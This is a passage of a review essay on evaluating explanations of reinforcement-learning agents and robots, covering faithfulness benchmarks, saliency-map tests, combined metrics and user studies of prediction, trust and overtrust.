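*XRL-Bench* (2024) offers a common platform for comparing explanation methods on reinforcement-learning agents. A newer benchmark, from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), tests explanations written by language models. The researchers trained three agents for Crafter, a game of survival and exploration. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions, such as why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions about what the agent would do if the state changed in a specific way. The researchers then make each change and run the agent. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that come true.

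| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The method in the last row, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims. For a claim such as "it made the pickaxe because it wanted iron", FAX might remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. It then drops or rewrites claims that the agent's behaviour contradicts. FAX uses about 39,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 15,000 without the tests.

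The language models' explanations all scored close to the maximum for fluency, whether or not they were faithful, so fluency is no evidence that an explanation is correct. The large gain from testing is partly to be expected, since FAX checks its claims with the same kind of state change that the benchmark uses for scoring. Kim and colleagues also did not test a language model that got equally many extra runs of the agent without aiming them at particular claims. Each explanation leads to its own predictions, so a cautious explanation may be tested on easier ones.

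An easy task can hide the problem completely. On familiar tables of data, where guessing would score 0.5, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74 by relying on general knowledge, while FAX scored 0.70. When the researchers removed the number of past crimes from the data on reoffending and retrained the classifier, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Tests of a household robot carry the same risk, because anyone can guess that it will avoid a chair. A good test includes states in which the robot being tested does something a sensible person wouldn't expect.

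### Planting a known cause

Testers usually don't know the right explanation of an agent's behavior, but they can build an agent whose behavior they know how to explain. Greydanus and colleagues did this with pixels that revealed an expert's next move. For a navigation robot, engineers could paint a stripe on the clear side of every training room. Before testing whether an explanation identifies the stripe, they would have to move the stripe to confirm that the robot follows it, because training can also produce a robot that ignores it.

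A method that passes this test can find the kind of cause that was planted. Planted causes tend to be simple and confined to one place, whereas a real policy may respond to a combination of twenty distances and the robot's recent speed. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that saliency maps cover only the current state and ignore an agent's plan, its goal and outside events. Tests that plant a cause in the current image can't reveal that weakness.

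### One change alters everything after it

A robot's action affects what it senses next. If it turns one extra degree, it will be five centimetres to the side after three metres, and all its readings will differ from then on. A tester therefore has to decide how long to maintain a change and what to measure. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and the agent's prediction of the outcome.

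Hiding an object from a robot can affect its behaviour, its predicted reward and the reward it can really expect in different ways. In the chair example, turning left was worth 11.56 and going straight on 7.87. If something hid the chair from the robot's sensors, the robot would value going straight on at 11.79 and do that instead of turning left. Its predicted reward would rise by 0.23, but the reward it could really expect would fall by 3.69. The chair would therefore look almost irrelevant on a map of what mattered for the Q-value, but crucial on a map of what mattered for the outcome.

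Some explanations identify critical moments instead of inputs. The usual test, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to disturb those moments and measure the loss in performance. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) replaces the agent's actions at the identified steps with random ones. It treats a larger loss of reward as the sign of a better explanation, but then lists smaller losses among its own method's strengths. A small loss could mean either that the agent recovers well or that the explanation identified the wrong moments.

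Such tests are slow because results vary by chance from run to run. If removing an input lowers a robot's success rate from 90 to 85 per cent, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 350 runs with the input and 350 without it.

### Combining the measures

Because so many measures conflict, some researchers look for an explanation that does well on all of them. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten measures into a common notation. Four of them check whether the values in a map rise and fall with the effect of removing the matching inputs, and six check only the order of importance. Guo and colleagues prove that a map with the best possible correlation for every series of removals would also be best on all ten measures.

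The proof assumes that such a map exists, but none does for the two sensors. Removing the first sensor's reading and then the second's lowers the braking force only at the second step, so the best map gives all the importance to the second sensor. If the order is reversed, the best map gives it all to the first.

Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce maps that score well. On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, it had the best or joint best average rank. But once trained, it produces maps without using the network it explains. If a robot learned something new, this explainer would keep producing the old maps until someone retrained it. Its explanation drift would therefore be zero, and it would fail any test that randomised the robot's weights.

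Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, would rather match the measure to the user's question. They separate "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and questions about one breed from questions about dogs in general. For a map that explains why a classifier chose B over A, they measure

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

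x_α is the image with the most highlighted share α of its pixels blacked out, f_A and f_B are the probabilities of the two classes, and AUC summarises the result as α goes from 10 to 90 per cent. A high score means that removing the highlighted pixels shifts probability from B to A.

For the navigation robot, the result of a test depends on which question is being explained. Removing the chair leaves the Q-value for turning left at 11.56, so the chair would seem irrelevant in a test of "Why left?" based only on that value. But removing it also reduces the lead of left over straight on from 3.69 to −0.23, so the chair is decisive in a test of "Why left and not straight on?"

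In experiments on image classifiers, one method scored highest on all four of the new measures but only third on an older measure of contrast. Elisha and colleagues treat this as evidence against the older measure, but without a known right answer, it could also be evidence against the new ones.

### Which test suits which explanation

Engineers can plant a known cause to check any kind of explanation. The other tests work only where an explanation makes the sort of claim that they examine:

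| Kind of explanation | Removing inputs | Randomising weights | Changing the named cause | Predicting new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | No, it names no inputs | Yes | No, it names no cause | Yes, by comparing percentages with results |
| Belief map or split reward | No | Little use, since training builds it alongside the Q-values | Partly, by removing the expected event from the scene | Partly, since a faithful belief map can be a poor forecast |
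| Saliency map | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the marked object | Hardly, since a map doesn't state an action |
| Surrogate model | Yes, in both the copy and the policy | Only after refitting | Yes, with any input the copy uses | Yes, as fidelity |
| Counterfactual explanation | No | Yes, by repeating the search | Yes, by running the policy in the stated state | Only near that state |
| Behaviour mode or named concept | No | Little use, since it is part of the controller | Yes, by setting its value by hand | Yes, if its name implies a particular action |
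| Internal feature | No | Only after retraining the autoencoder | Yes, by strengthening or removing it | Partly, if it precedes an action |
| Written reasoning | No, unless it names inputs | Little use, since the text becomes nonsense | Yes, by editing the text | Yes, by turning each claim into a prediction |

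## What experiments with users have found

A faithful explanation is of little use if people misunderstand it, and only experiments with people can show whether they do. Such experiments are still uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

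### What the studies measure

Researchers measure four things. *Satisfaction* is how people rate an explanation, such as for its clarity or completeness. *Trust* is how much they say they would rely on the robot, or how often they follow its advice. *Prediction* is whether they can tell what the robot will do or what goal it is pursuing. *Joint performance* is how well the person and the robot do a task together, measured, for example, by the share of correct decisions.

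Explanations can raise users' satisfaction and trust without helping them predict the robot or work with it better, because a plausible explanation can misrepresent how the robot makes decisions or be useless for predicting what it will do. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), people trusted explanations more when they described more of a robot's route, even when people knew that a shorter explanation covered everything important for reaching the goal.

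More trust isn't always better, because a good explanation should lower people's trust in a robot that often fails. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, asked participants after each scenario whether they trusted the system and, separately, whether they thought it had done what it should. With both answers, researchers can tell whether people trust a system even when they think it acted wrongly.

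### Percentages or Q-values

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial of success percentages. The researchers recruited 228 people through a website for paid online tasks, then discarded the answers of about a fifth who had finished in less than five minutes, leaving 183. Each participant saw eight robot moves in pictures or videos, including two by a physical humanoid robot. The robot explained each move with either Q-values or chances of success, chosen at random, and participants rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

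| Participants | Form of the explanation | Q-values | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | Chosen action only | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| 84 non-experts | Contrast with another action | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| 22 experts in machine learning | Chosen action only | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| 22 experts in machine learning | Contrast with another action | 7.26 | 8.15 |

Non-experts clearly preferred percentages. Their preference for contrasts is less certain, because the contrasting explanations always covered different moves from the others, and some moves may have been easier to explain. For the sorting arm, for example, the explanation without a contrast was about moving right, while the one with a contrast was about grabbing an object rather than moving left.

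One of the percentages shown to participants was probably wrong. They read that moving right gave the arm a 55.1 per cent chance of completing its task, based on a Q-value of 0.237, but with the arm's total reward of 3, the conversion formula gives 44.9 per cent. The two figures add up to 100, so somebody may have left out the formula's last step. Participants still rated this explanation clearly above the middle of the scale, since they had no way of noticing the error. Cruz and colleagues did not measure trust or prediction, and they acknowledge that participants only watched the tasks.

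### Predicting the next move

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's moves. They showed 81 people online an agent crossing a small grid to reach a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers arranged the first round so that every guess was wrong. Participants then saw one kind of explanation, or none, and predicted in two more rounds whether the agent would go up or down.

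| Explanation | Participants who got both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Sentence about dangers and goals | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 14 of 21 |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences included phrases such as "dangerous blue obstacles", which gave participants the one fact they were missing, so a label on the blue shapes might have worked just as well. Participants gave the sentences the highest average ratings on every question except trust. For the more complex game with 15 predictors, the researchers report automated checks but no results from participants.

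Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used a harder task, the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method needs a person to draw a graph showing which quantities in the game affect which others. Software then learns the strength of each link from the agent's experience. An explanation gives the immediate reason for an action and the final goal. For example, it might say that the agent builds supply depots because it needs more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings.

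The study had 120 online participants, split equally among four groups. They watched five clips of the agent, and those who received explanations could ask why it had or hadn't done something. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, short | 10.90 |
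| Causal, with every small action | 10.20 |
| Which quantity the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little from the clips. The short causal explanations raised scores by 2.4 points, equivalent to slightly more than one more correct prediction out of eight. The longer version was not significantly better than no explanation.

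People who received the short causal explanations predicted better than those who received none, but they did not rate their own understanding or their trust in the agent significantly higher. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

The method may not suit robots that move continuously. In tests without human participants, its equations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions with up to 95 per cent accuracy, but predicted a simulated two-legged walker's actions with only 57 per cent accuracy.

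### Saliency maps, reward bars or both

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, invited 124 people without a background in AI to two-hour laboratory sessions. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars that split each Q-value by type of reward, and others saw both or neither. All participants predicted each decision before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

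Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The two kinds also helped people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The reward bars revealed that the agent's estimates wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking enemies. This happened because the agent had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which had hit allies. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. They could not have discovered it from the agent's play, because the agent never seemed to attack an ally when it had another option.

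Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of these, people could predict correctly by assuming that the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health, but some people with both explanations tried to take every map and bar into account. At two other decisions, where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing.

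Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, but the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand.

### Guessing what the agent wants

Two surveys from the University of Southampton tested explanations in the form of videos showing what the agent did at a similar moment in the past. In the first survey, Towers asked 26 student volunteers to rate several explanations of Atari agents from 1 to 5. Three kinds of video averaged 3.3 to 4.0, and two kinds of saliency map averaged 2.5. The highest-rated videos also included human-written descriptions of the agent's skills.

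The second survey tested whether people could use such explanations. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people online game screens, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which goal that agent had. The survey collected 400 answers for each kind of explanation, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

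| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers after reading it were little better than guesses. They rated the summary of expected rewards lowest, although it led to the second most accurate answers. Most of its advantage came from one agent, whose goal was to lose a life quickly. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs.

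With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people could match saliency maps to scenes from Pac-Man, but this doesn't require knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. The SARFA maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, but those players already knew the goal of chess and only needed to know which pieces to look at.

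The videos' success is good evidence for showing users examples of a robot's behaviour. It is weaker evidence on whether explaining the network helps, because participants could often see the agent pursuing its goal. An owner who has watched a robot clean the kitchen every day has already seen many examples of its behaviour.

### Overtrust and noticing mistakes

*Overtrust* means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. The Ms. Pac-Man survey shows how an explanation could contribute to it. When participants saw only the next action, they were "very confident" in 48 answers, but only 10 of those were correct. A person who is confident but wrong about where a robot is heading might stand in its way.

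Studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of software that searches for good settings. Trust scores rose whether the explanations used rules, pictures or ordinary language. With rules, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. But participants' familiarity with such systems also rose, so some of the extra trust may have come from practice.

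*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reached a different result with classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some explanations were faithful to how the classifier worked, and others were random. Neither kind raised the trust people reported, and with the best classifier, explanations lowered it. With the 76 per cent classifier, people followed its answers most often when the explanations were faithful and rejected them most often when the explanations were random. Participants were labelling the same examples themselves, so they could compare the answer and the explanation with their own judgement.

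Explanations can also help people work with a faulty robot. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot checked locations for threats before a human teammate entered. One version of the robot had a faulty camera, so it missed threats detectable only by sight and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, while others also heard details such as how confident it was. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions by the participants. This is one of the few results on how well people and robots perform together.

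In these cases, as in the road test where the self-driving car's display barely registered a cyclist, people could check the explanation against something they saw or knew, and then overrule the machine. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, people could check the explanation only against a still picture, and never learned whether their answers were right. Their accuracy was 32 per cent on the first question and 31 per cent on the last. But feedback alone isn't enough. Anderson and colleagues' participants saw the agent's actual choice after every prediction and still did not improve over the 14 decisions.

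For a household robot, a display of the objects it has detected would therefore be a better safeguard than a fluent explanation of why it last turned. An owner can quickly see if a toddler in the room is missing from the display, but can't check whether the robot turned "to be safe", as it claimed.

### Adapting explanations to one user

Someone who lives with a robot soon tires of hearing the same explanation. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built a system that remembers what each user has already learned. After every explanation, a language model extracts facts such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles" and stores them with the date. When the user asks another question, the system looks for related facts and estimates the chance that the user still remembers them:

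$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here t is the time since the user last heard the fact, and λ sets how quickly they are likely to forget it. If λ is 0.05 per day, the estimate is 70 per cent after a week and 22 per cent after a month. The explanation is shorter when the user is likely to remember more.

Gebellí and colleagues tested several versions of the system in simulated conversations about a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. The best version first wrote a full explanation and then used it to search the user's memory record. If the same topic had been explained a week earlier, this version shortened the new explanation by 39 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for an unfamiliar topic. After a month, the figures were 26 and 4 per cent. No people took part, so the results show that the system can adjust the length of an explanation, but not that users understand the shorter versions.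 The researchers plan a long-term study to test whether they do.

Tests with people are encouraging but limited. In *Not all users are the same* (2021), a robot adapted its explanations to its estimate of the user's type. These explanations did better on every measure, including the time participants needed, than explanations designed to suit every type of user.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three explanation designs. Participants gave the highest ratings to the one that balanced detail and clarity. After the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, which increases the risk of chance findings, its advantage over one of the other designs was still significant for completeness (p = 0.046), but not for sufficient detail (p = 0.058) or dependability (p = 0.134).

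A robot that keeps learning creates another problem for a memory like Gebellí's. Suppose the system has stored that the user knows the robot can't open the lower drawer, and an update then teaches the robot to open it. The user's belief is now wrong, but the system would still explain less because of it. The formula accounts for the user forgetting a fact but not for the fact becoming false. After each update, the manufacturer would have to find the outdated facts and have the robot correct them.

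### When the robot changes between sessions

*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) comes closest to this situation. Participants interacted over five sessions with a robot that kept learning new objects. The researchers compared learning methods, some of which made the robot forget earlier objects. Participants' trust fell over the sessions whichever method the robot used. Only one of the forgetful methods, labelled FT, led participants to trust the robot less throughout the study than a robot with a good memory. With another method that forgot some objects, the difference appeared in just one session.

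Better memory alone did not keep trust from falling. The study compared learning methods rather than explanations, so we don't know whether telling people what the robot had learned or forgotten would have helped.

In a direct test, researchers could give two groups the same robot, update its policy between sessions, and explain the change to only one group. Both groups would then predict the robot's actions in scenes where the update had changed its behaviour and in scenes where it hadn't. The unchanged scenes are needed because a message about new behaviour could make people doubt skills that still work. The researchers should also include scenes where the robot takes the same action for new reasons, and let participants ask what would happen if an object moved.

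### From a screen to a robot in the room

The best explanation depends on what the person needs to do. Engineers looking for faults in a robot's estimates have good reason to use reward bars. Short videos of similar situations have the strongest evidence for helping people understand what a robot is trying to achieve. Short sentences that name a danger or a goal have helped people predict the next move in simple settings. Non-experts like percentages, but these studies did not test whether percentages helped them predict or supervise a robot.

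Most of this evidence comes from people at a computer, who differ from a robot's future users. Seventy-eight per cent of Anderson and colleagues' participants had played at least ten hours of similar strategy games. The people in the percentage trial were experienced online workers with good performance records. An older person who needs a robot's help at home may have neither kind of experience.

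Online participants also have little reason to think hard about each answer. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to about 15, and the researchers say they would add attention checks if they repeated it. A person standing next to a moving robot has a stronger motive to understand it, but much less time. If eight minutes was sometimes too short for people to use maps and bars on a screen, few could use them while also avoiding a moving robot.

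The failures probably apply to physical robots more than the successes do, at least for new users. Someone who can't work out an agent's goal from a saliency map at a desk is unlikely to manage it in a busy kitchen. Owners might learn to read these maps over several months, but a 14-minute survey can't test that. Trust ratings are the least likely to carry over, because a wrong guess about a robot arm, unlike one about Ms. Pac-Man, could lead to an injury.
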